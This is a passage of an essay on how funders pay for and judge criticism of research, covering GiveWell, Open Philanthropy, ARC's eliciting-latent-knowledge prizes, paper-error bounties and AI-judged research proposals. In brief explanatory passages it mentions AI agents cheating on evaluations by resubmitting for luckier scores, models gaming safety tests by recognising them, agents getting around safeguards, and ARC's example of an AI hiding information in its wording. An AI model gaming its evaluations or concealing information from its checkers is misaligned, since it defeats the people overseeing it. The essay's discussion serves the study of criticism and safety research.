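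GiveWell expected the entries to move some money between programmes, but not to add or remove any recommended charity. Some entrants proposed things GiveWell was already doing, which showed it that its work was hard to follow. A researcher listed 100 separate suggestions from all the entries to track, which makes good ones less likely to be overlooked.

The critique that inspired GiveWell's contest seems to have mattered more than the winning entries. In July 2022, before GiveWell announced the contest, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the benefits of treating children for worms fade over time. Their critique also won $1,000 in the effective altruism contest. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate by 10 to 30%, and thought doing so earlier would have affected $2 million to $8 million in grants.

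*GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) explains why such contests can be worthwhile even if they change little. When a funder gives away tens of millions of dollars, improving its results by even a fraction of a percent is valuable. GiveWell's prizes came to about 0.035% of the roughly $340 million it granted in 2024, so they would pay for themselves if they made a year's grants of that size 0.035% more effective. This doesn't count the time staff spent reading entries.

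GiveWell's staff also criticised their own work in 2023, a practice known as red teaming, and found four mistakes and ten neglected questions. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, this led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to not make about $20 million in grants that it otherwise would have. Most of the difference came from comparing several sources on how many people die of a disease instead of relying on one. For example, GiveWell directed more than $29 million to malaria programmes in Chad after finding that its usual source greatly underestimated the disease there.

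The comparison is not quite fair to the outsiders, because these are GiveWell's own rough estimates, made after a year of grants, whereas it assessed the contest within a few months. But insiders do have advantages. They can read unpublished documents, they know which grants are coming up, and their colleagues can't easily ignore them. However, they may also share their colleagues' blind spots, and one of the four mistakes was talking too little to outside experts.

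*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (GiveWell, 2025) describes how GiveWell used AI models to criticize its research on six subjects. For each subject, staff gave a model the research, asked for about 15 criticisms and checked them, which took them about 75 minutes. About 15% of the criticisms were useful, though GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised this to about 30% by December 2025. At those rates, each useful criticism took roughly half an hour of staff time at first and about a quarter of an hour later. One criticism, about water dispensers, was reasonable but cited focus groups that never took place.

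The models rarely raised anything new about bed nets, one of the subjects GiveWell had studied most thoroughly, and GiveWell did not expect criticism from AI to cause major changes to its grants. If AI can produce objections with almost no effort, Habryka's point that they are easy to make and hard to check applies even more strongly. Funders will then gain less by paying for more objections than by paying people to find out which ones are right.

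### Judges who keep their views

In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, asked for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Six of them shared $225,000 (Open Philanthropy, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*). The winners did not have to develop safer AI or propose a research programme, and most argued that the danger was smaller than Open Philanthropy believed.

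When readers asked how the contest had affected Open Philanthropy, Schukraft replied that he would not interpret the entries as having moved the judges' views "a ton". The announcement did not mention any changes to grants. This may mean that the judges' views were sound, that the entries were weak, or that the judges could not recognise a good objection from someone with a very different worldview. The organisers had worried about this last possibility before the contest.

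Readers disagreed sharply with the choice of winners. One of the two top essays argued that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years, because interest rates would be higher if they did. Some readers found this obvious, and others thought Mowshowitz had refuted it months earlier. Mowshowitz said it hadn't occurred to him to enter his rebuttal. He also expected most of the effort to be wasted, because the judges had said they disagreed with parts of the winning essays without saying which. A funder could avoid this waste by publishing the judges' reasons and paying for the best reply to each winner.

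Open Philanthropy called the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament on existential risk the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and gave the institute a separate $75,000 for it. As with GiveWell, some of the most useful criticism came from work that had begun before the funder announced its contest. Two cases don't establish a rule, but a months-long tournament is hard to finance with a prize that its organisers may not win.

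### Paying for counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Christiano, used prizes differently in 2022. It was working on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In one example of the problem, an AI predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. Thieves take the diamond and feed the camera a fake picture. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, while a person looking at the picture believes it is still there. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows instead of what a person would believe.

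In ARC's research, one side proposed a method and the other described a possible situation in which it would fail. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that survived every counterexample ARC had already described. A method qualified if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it, even if the method did not solve the problem.

For example, several people proposed rewarding the AI when its answers helped a second AI with some task, since honest answers ought to be useful. ARC replied that the first AI could hide information in its choice of words. It considered this an easy objection and gave at most $1,000 to proposals that couldn't answer it. Other entrants had restricted the wording of the answers to prevent the AI from hiding information this way. To break their methods, ARC had to imagine an AI that sent information by making up details nobody could check,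 such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. Because this required a further assumption, ARC awarded those proposals full prizes.

ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them. Some contained counterexamples or tricks it had not seen before, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and none solved the problem. ARC had also wanted to help newcomers understand its research, so it didn't judge the contest only by the new ideas it produced.

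The scheme mainly paid people for building proposals, which ARC then criticised. But ARC said that proposals with new counterexamples could win, and it allowed people to describe a broad idea and then show why every method of that kind must fail. A critic could therefore meet the demand for a proposal by describing an approach and refuting it. Entrants had to trust ARC's judgment, though, because ARC came up with the objections, decided whether a proposal had survived them and paid the winners.

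The first round of ARC's ELK contest gave $70,000 to eight people. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, someone who had won an earlier prize suggested a way to pay people who help others build. He estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without a comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each person the average of what they add over every order in which people could join. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, because nobody has developed the idea yet, and half the value if it comes second. The average is a quarter, so the writer suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize. The same rule could reward a critic whose objection led someone else to a better method, as long as builders were equally honest about what they owed.

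Anthropic reversed ARC's roles in February 2025 by building a safeguard and paying other people to break it. Of 339 participants, four got the protected model to answer all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Participants could win without offering a better safeguard. Such a contest works when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure, and it is much easier to agree that a model has given a forbidden answer than that a research programme is misguided.

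### Bounties for errors in papers

ERROR, a programme that psychologists started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays people to check influential scientific papers. It has 250,000 Swiss francs for about 100 papers over four years. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper and up to 2,500 more for finding errors, depending on how serious the errors are. Authors who agree to the check receive a small payment. Reviewers do not have to offer a better theory or run a better experiment.

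Suppose one paper in ten contains a serious error, and a reviewer who spends 40 hours on a paper will always find it. A bounty of 2,500 francs alone would then pay an average of 250 francs per paper, or about 6 francs an hour, and few qualified people would accept that. Adding the fixed fee raises the average to 1,250 francs, or about 31 francs an hour. The fee also pays reviewers for finding that a paper is sound, which a bounty for errors does not. Such findings are useful, just as the critic's silence in the earlier example of the developer and the alarm was useful evidence that approach A was sound.

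ERROR asks authors for their consent because its reviewers usually need the data and code behind a paper. Having these makes the checks more thorough, but authors who suspect that their work is weak can refuse. GiveWell's contest can be judged by whether its funder makes better grants, but ERROR aims to correct the scientific record, so the useful measure is how many serious errors lead to corrections that other researchers notice.

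### Publication as payment

Academics often care more about a publication than about a few thousand dollars, because publications help them get jobs. In machine learning, the most prestigious place to publish is usually a conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that the big conferences create a separate track for "Refutations and Critiques". Conferences accept some flawed papers and even give them awards, but generally have no procedure for correcting them. In one case, a researcher found that a new training method had looked better than a standard one only because the new method's developers had set up the standard one badly. He explained this on Twitter and never wrote a paper, because he thought the field wouldn't value it.

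Under the proposal, a critic submits a paper about an earlier publication, and reviewers judge whether the criticism is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The original authors can respond. The conference links accepted criticism to the original paper so that readers find both. Schaeffer and colleagues use "constructive" to mean that a paper should improve collective understanding and keep a professional tone. It may offer a correction, another interpretation or better practices, but it doesn't have to provide a rival method.

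They deliberately do not limit the track to replications, because people can reproduce a result exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some well-known papers predicted that AI models would deteriorate as they learned from text written by earlier models. Later researchers pointed out that the prediction assumed developers would discard all the human writing they had used before. When models learned from a mixture of old and new data, they deteriorated little or not at all. Critics may also object that a claim is too vague to test. Carlini complained that the inventors of one privacy technique never defined privacy, which made it impossible to write a paper showing that the technique failed.

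One objection is that critics can already publish at these conferences, and a critique of reinforcement learning research won an award in 2021. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and sometimes have ties to its authors. A second objection is that the track would encourage nit-picking and feuds, which they hope strict criteria would prevent. Refutations can also be wrong. Critics of one method for resisting attacks had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments, so Schaeffer and colleagues suggest extra rounds of discussion with the original authors.

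They also say that peer review can't catch enough errors because reviewers are unpaid, short of time and too few for the more than 27,000 papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2025, yet the new track would depend on the same reviewers. It might still work for flaws that are easier to confirm than to find, since a reviewer can sometimes confirm in a day a flaw that took a critic a year to find. They acknowledge that much of the evidence that the field undervalues criticism is anecdotal.

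Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in NeurIPS's 2025 track for position papers. NeurIPS did not commit to the idea by accepting the paper, and no large machine learning conference seems to have created such a track. As a precedent, NeurIPS added a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 after deciding that researchers had too little incentive to work on them. A track at NeurIPS might address Romero's worry that hiring committees would ignore replications even if journals published them, since committees in machine learning already value NeurIPS papers.

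An earlier, smaller experiment was the 2018 NeurIPS workshop *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*. In their call for papers, the organisers welcomed papers about problems with no clear remedy but "particularly" encouraged those that proposed a solution or a way forward. They also asked for negative results, including unexplained ones if the researchers could show why the failure was interesting.

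### Who supports critics for years?

A prize can pay for an essay, but criticism of a whole field may take years. Universities have probably supported more of this work than any charity. Dreyfus, Bender and Narayanan all criticised AI while holding university posts. Tenured professors keep their salaries even if their criticism is unpopular. Critics outside universities depend mainly on foundations and rich individuals.

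| Organisation | Main work | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| DAIR, founded by Gebru | Research on AI's existing harms | $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, at its launch in 2021 |
| AI Now Institute | Criticism of the AI industry's power | Foundations; says it accepts no corporate donations |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Campaign to halt the development of superintelligence | Individual donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund; sought $6 million in late 2025 |
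| METR | Tests of AI models | Donations; says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations |

Complete funding figures for 2026 don't exist yet, because US charities file their accounts after the year ends. Older figures suggest that alignment research gets much more money than criticism does. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical safety research, more than six times what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hoped to raise that winter. AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers and don't publish what they spend on them.

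The funding gap between critics and builders depends on who counts as a critic. In October 2025, ten US foundations announced Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative to make AI serve people. If a tenth of that went to organisations that mainly criticise AI, they would share $10 million a year. Much of the funding for alignment also pays for testers, whose results can be very critical. Equal spending would not be a sensible goal, because the best share for critics depends on how often they discover something and how many builders the field already has.

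### Independence from companies and large donors

A company that pays its critics can influence them without asking for anything. In 2017 the think tank New America parted ways with a team that studied monopolies, two months after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European fine against Google. Google and the family foundation of its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had given New America more than $21 million over the years. New America denied that Google had any part in the decision and blamed Lynn's behaviour towards colleagues. Outsiders can't tell whether this is true, but either way, other researchers funded by the same donor may become more careful about criticising it.

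Testers face a similar problem. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract prevented it from revealing the funding until OpenAI announced a new model's results in December 2024, and some mathematicians who had written problems did not know about it. Epoch later said it should have been more open. The funding did not make the problems easier, but readers had less reason to trust OpenAI's score than they realised.

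A tester that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. METR needs access to unreleased models, which a company could withdraw if it dislikes METR's findings. A rule requiring companies to give access to outside evaluators chosen by someone else would do more for testers' independence than another donation.

Relying on one large donor carries a different risk. An organisation with ten equal donors loses a tenth of its income if it offends one of them, while an organisation with a single donor loses everything. Ten donors provide less protection if they share friends or investments. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn's fund still supports the campaign for a halt, which shows that investors don't always protect their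 investments from criticism. Open Philanthropy also recommended $6.3 million in grants to the Forecasting Research Institute two months after the end of the tournament that challenged its views. But donors still decide which critics are worth hearing, and they can exclude a critic without ever withdrawing a grant.

Critics who avoid donors by selling books or newsletters depend on their readers, who may not want to hear that AI has improved. Opponents can also attack critics over their funding. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it and asked about their links to Musk. Some of them said he had never funded them. Critics who publish their donors in advance won't prevent such demands, but they let readers judge whether the suspicion is justified.

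### Matching the payment to the criticism

A fixed fee with a bonus suits small errors, because a reviewer can check a calculation regardless of who found the mistake. Finding flaws in a research plan requires understanding the plan's purpose, so an internal red team or a counterexample prize is usually better. Objections to a whole field take the longest to develop and are the hardest to judge, and the judges often belong to the field. Long grants suit these objections best, preferably from several donors who don't all share the field's assumptions.

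| Method | Best suited to | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee and bonus for errors | Small errors in papers and data | Reviewers exaggerate minor faults; authors of weak papers refuse the check |
| Counterexample prize | Research plans and safeguards with a precise aim | Entrants submit slight variations; the sponsor changes what counts as a failure |
| Internal red team | A funder's own plans and estimates | Staff choose problems that won't embarrass their managers |
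| Open contest | Flawed plans, and new arguments from outsiders | Entrants write what the judges like; the funder looks open-minded and changes nothing |
| Refutations track | Published results and the conclusions people draw from them | Critics pick famous targets; rivals and friends review each other |
| Long-term grants | Objections to a whole field | Donors choose agreeable critics; critics keep a problem alive to keep their grants |

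A funder can make most of these methods harder to game by announcing beforehand which decision the criticism could change and what evidence would change it. For example, Open Philanthropy could have named a grant it would reconsider if the judges lowered their estimate of the risk by half. Entrants would then have known what they needed to show, and anyone could have checked afterwards whether the funder kept its word.

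## How to weigh a critic's claims

Funders and other readers of criticism have to decide whether to believe it. Examining an objection thoroughly can take days, so it makes sense to start with questions that take minutes. Is the claim specific? What would show that it is wrong? Does the criticized approach depend on the premise under attack? Has the critic answered replies? How did the critic's earlier predictions turn out? Who pays for the critic's work? A critic can do well on all six questions without having built anything.

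### Criticism that everyone applauds

In 2022, during the effective altruists' criticism contest, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguished sweeping criticism of a whole field from specific criticism of something its members do. He argued that psychiatrists at a conference will happily agree that their field is racist or serves capitalism, because agreeing doesn't commit them to anything. They are much less pleased by a complaint about something they personally do, such as charging patients who miss appointments. He thought the powerful prefer sweeping criticism, whereas many people assume they prefer narrow complaints because those leave the system alone.

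A reader can ask who would have to do something differently if a criticism were right. If the answer is nobody, agreement from the people criticised doesn't show that the critic has achieved anything. Most AI executives, for example, would agree that the industry should take safety more seriously, and they could do so without changing anything. But if a tester tells one of them that a model got its safety score by recognising the test, the company may have to delay a product.

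But some sweeping criticism is very hard to accept. The call to halt AI development is extremely sweeping, and companies that agreed to it would lose their main business. Broad criticism can also have a gradual effect. A reviewer whose piece Alexander had discussed replied that students of development economics read about past projects' failures to avoid repeating them, although no single decision follows from such reading. An angry response doesn't show that a critic is right, since false accusations also make people angry.

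### What would show the critic wrong, and what depends on it

The title *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gives no date or measure of progress, so people could keep arguing about it after ChatGPT appeared. A critic who predicts that the best agent will still fail one in ten tasks on a named test in December 2027 tells readers exactly what to check. Claims that aren't forecasts can also be refutable. For example, someone could refute Großmann's claim that no general procedure can guarantee alignment by proving that one exists.

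An objection can be specific and correct and still make little difference. Suppose a developer's argument for safety needs three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true. All three hold with probability 0.73. An objection that lowers one of them to 50% reduces that probability to about 0.41. Suppose instead that the developer has three independent safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working, and any one of them would be enough. At least one works with probability 0.875. An objection that shows one of them cannot work lowers this only to 0.75. Readers should therefore find out whether an approach needs the premise under attack or could do without it. Segerie had to go through the arguments for interpretability one by one because any of them might have been enough to justify the research.

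### Has the critic answered replies?

The philosopher Helen Longino proposed four norms for communities that want criticism to improve their knowledge. A community needs recognised places to publish criticism, standards that both sides accept, and members whose views change in response to objections. Its members should also treat one another as intellectual equals, with some allowance for differences in expertise. A strict requirement that critics build alternatives fits badly with this last norm, because it excludes people who have the relevant knowledge but haven't built a rival system.

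Longino's norms are for whole communities, but readers can hold a single critic to the norm of responding to objections. They can find the best reply to the critic's argument and check whether later versions address it. For example, anyone who repeats LeCun's argument about accumulating errors should now explain why it still applies to models that go back and correct their mistakes. This check is fairer than counting unanswered replies, since a well-known critic may receive more replies than anyone could answer.

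### Scoring a record of forecasts

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how accurate a set of forecasts was. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggeration doesn't pay on average. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

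Here is an invented example in which a critic and a developer forecast the same five events. The squared errors are in brackets.

| Event within a year | Happened? | Critic | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a difficult benchmark | Yes | 20% (0.64) | 80% (0.04) |
| A tester breaks a new safeguard | Yes | 90% (0.01) | 30% (0.49) |
| An agent runs a warehouse without help | No | 10% (0.01) | 60% (0.36) |
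| A well-known safety result fails to replicate | Yes | 70% (0.09) | 20% (0.64) |
| The government requires tests before release | No | 30% (0.09) | 40% (0.16) |
| Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The developer would have done better by saying 50% every time. The critic did well overall, but one bad mistake about the benchmark accounts for three quarters of the critic's total error. A reader might trust this critic more about faults than about the limits of what AI can do.

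Five forecasts are too few for much confidence. Even if every probability the critic gave were exactly right, luck would typically move the score by about 0.1 in either direction. Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, because anyone can get close to 0 by forecasting events that are nearly certain. The list also has to include every forecast the critic made, so Marcus's review of his own financial predictions counts for less than a stranger's review of all of them would. If a critic has no record, a grant-maker can ask for ten forecasts with the application and score them before renewing the grant.

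### What a bet can settle

In December 2024 Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three of the tasks require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

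The odds matter as much as the tasks. If both men cared only about the money, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought AI had at least a 91% chance of succeeding (20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.91), while Marcus could reasonably have accepted even if he thought the chance was 90%. We can therefore infer very little about how confident Marcus was. Brundage appears very confident, but he may simply have wanted to encourage public bets and not have minded giving to charity.

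This bet can settle whether AI reached a particular standard by a particular date, but only if the judges agree on what the standard means. Brundage can't win unless AI completes at least one of the three prize-worthy tasks, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how hard it could be to agree on those. The judges might have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, and whether Alpoge's part in it amounted to "little or no human involvement". The result also won't show why AI succeeded or failed. Marcus wins whether AI completes seven of the tasks or none, and neither outcome would show whether his hybrid of symbols and neural networks is the best way to build AI.

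### Objections that no forecast can test

Dismissing Minsky and Papert's theorems because their conjecture about larger networks failed would be a mistake, since anyone with the training can check the proofs. A record of forecasts shows how well someone predicts events. It is little help in judging a conceptual objection, such as the complaint that preference data leave out people's reasons, because people who disagree about the objection could make the same predictions about a model's behavior.

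Readers who can't judge a critic's argument themselves have to rely partly on who is making it. For this purpose, the critic's past arguments are better evidence than their past forecasts. If experts have checked several of those arguments and found them sound, the next one deserves more of a reader's time.

Readers can also apply the argument to something familiar and see whether it leads to a conclusion they would reject. Großmann's point that human values give AI no single fixed target also applies to schools and courts, which have to serve people who disagree about their purpose. Most people still think schools and courts can be better or worse. So the argument may show that perfect alignment is impossible, but it doesn't show that work on alignment is useless.

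### Money and harmful dissent

Knowing who pays a critic helps a reader decide what to check. Funding doesn't make a valid argument invalid, but the propagandists in the simulations misled people by sharing only the genuine findings that suited them. A reader should therefore ask a critic with a financial interest for any results they left out. This applies to a rival builder such as LeCun and to a safety group whose donors own shares in an AI company.

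In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that dissent from a hypothesis harms science when four conditions hold together: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences, the dissenters' research breaks established standards, the research avoids risks to producers by increasing risks to the public, and these two kinds of risk fall largely on different people. They were thinking of climate science, where researchers spend time answering hostile attacks and may become afraid to say what they think.

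A sloppy company-funded study that denies the company's agents are dangerous could meet all four of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. An equally sloppy study that exaggerates the danger would not, because it errs on the side of protecting the public, though it might waste just as much of other researchers' time. The conditions describe one kind of harmful dissent, so a study that doesn't meet them may still be harmful.

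Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt* that no such test is reliable. It is hard to know a critic's motives, and someone with bad motives may still have a good objection. Scientists disagree about what their standards require and about when a critic has responded adequately, so Longino's norms don't separate good dissent from bad either. Judging which mistakes would be severe depends on values that people don't share. Scientists could also use such a test to silence useful critics, or honest critics might keep quiet for fear of failing it. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather address the reasons the public distrusts scientists.

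Their objection is especially strong in AI, where METR and LeCun disagreed about whether the Hugging Face incident was an example of misalignment. The field has few established standards for such questions, so a funder who excluded critics for violating those standards would mostly be enforcing its own opinions. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are still useful for deciding which studies to check most carefully.

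### How much evidence to demand when the field moves fast

Even a careful reader may have to decide before good evidence exists. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which ignores some informative evidence because its rules have to work for people who are biased or have something to gain. Scientific rules such as peer review also make science slower than the most far-sighted individuals. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus.

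Cotra is very worried about AI but doesn't want governments to drop these rules. If policy could rest on weaker evidence, Cotra expects this would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI regulation. But AI may change too fast for the rules to work. In 2025 METR published a randomised experiment in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because some programmers dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on. They didn't want to risk having to do their usual work without AI.

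Any critic with poor evidence can say there is no time to collect more, so readers should ask for the earliest measurement that would show whether the critic is right. Cotra thinks researchers have plenty to measure, since the public record already contains thousands of examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. Cotra also hopes that a scientific consensus could form as quickly as AI develops.

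How much evidence to demand also depends on what the critic wants people to do. Suppose a critic warns of a fault that would cause $100 million of damage. A safeguard that would prevent the damage costs $1 million, so it is worth buying if the warning is more than 1% likely to be right. Cancelling the product would also prevent the damage but would cost $50 million, so it is worth doing only if the warning is more than 50% likely to be right. A reader who gives the warning a 10% chance should pay for the safeguard and keep the product. If they required the same probability for both actions, they would either reject the safeguard or cancel the product.

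### When AI can write the alternative too

Language models have made objections easy to produce, and AI agents can now do the same for some kinds of alternative. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and making things up. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

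Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to develop a method. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents would overtake the best human idea for about $130, not counting the chips for training, while a single human idea could cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

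The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The researchers had one attempt each, with no revisions, while the agents' method was the best of about 150. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. But the experiment shows that a critic with a modest budget can now offer a tested alternative alongside some objections without knowing much about the problem.

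As AI makes prototypes easier to build, having built one becomes a weaker sign that a critic is serious. Suppose that 50% of serious critics used to build a working prototype, compared with 5% of other critics. A prototype then multiplied the odds that a critic was serious by 10. If AI raises those shares to 90% and 60%, a prototype multiplies the odds by only 1.5. This doesn't yet apply to rivals to the largest language models, which most critics still can't afford to train.

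If anyone can produce objections and alternatives, the difficulty is choosing among them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose well among proposals for safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

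With only 92 pairs, a model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. Some of the failures came from the order in which models saw the two proposals. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order changed the models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points.

Good human judgement seems scarce too. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when they felt confident, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs with a large difference in score. Nobody carried out the projects to see which worked better, so even when the researchers agreed, they may have chosen the wrong proposal. *SoundnessBench*, a larger test of 1,099 machine-learning proposals by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), has a similar limit because its labels come from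 reviewers' scores.

AI does better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to do equally well. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

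Better judgement alone won't be enough to pick out the correct objections when most are wrong. Suppose AI writes 1,000 objections to a research plan and 50 of them are correct. A judge who classifies each objection correctly 77% of the time will accept about 38 of the correct ones and 219 of the wrong ones, so only 15% of the accepted objections will be correct. If the judge is right 60% of the time, only 7% will be. A funder can do much better if objections come with a test that a program can run, such as a prompt that is supposed to break a safeguard. A critic who wants a busy funder's attention should therefore put more effort into such a test than into an alternative.

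Critics can also point out what nobody is measuring. Chen and colleagues note that their agents can't reduce a fault that has no benchmark. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects AI to take over safety tasks whose scores anyone can check, while people still decide which scores are worth improving. A critic who identifies an overlooked danger and shows how to measure it would give such agents something to work on, and could leave them to look for a remedy.
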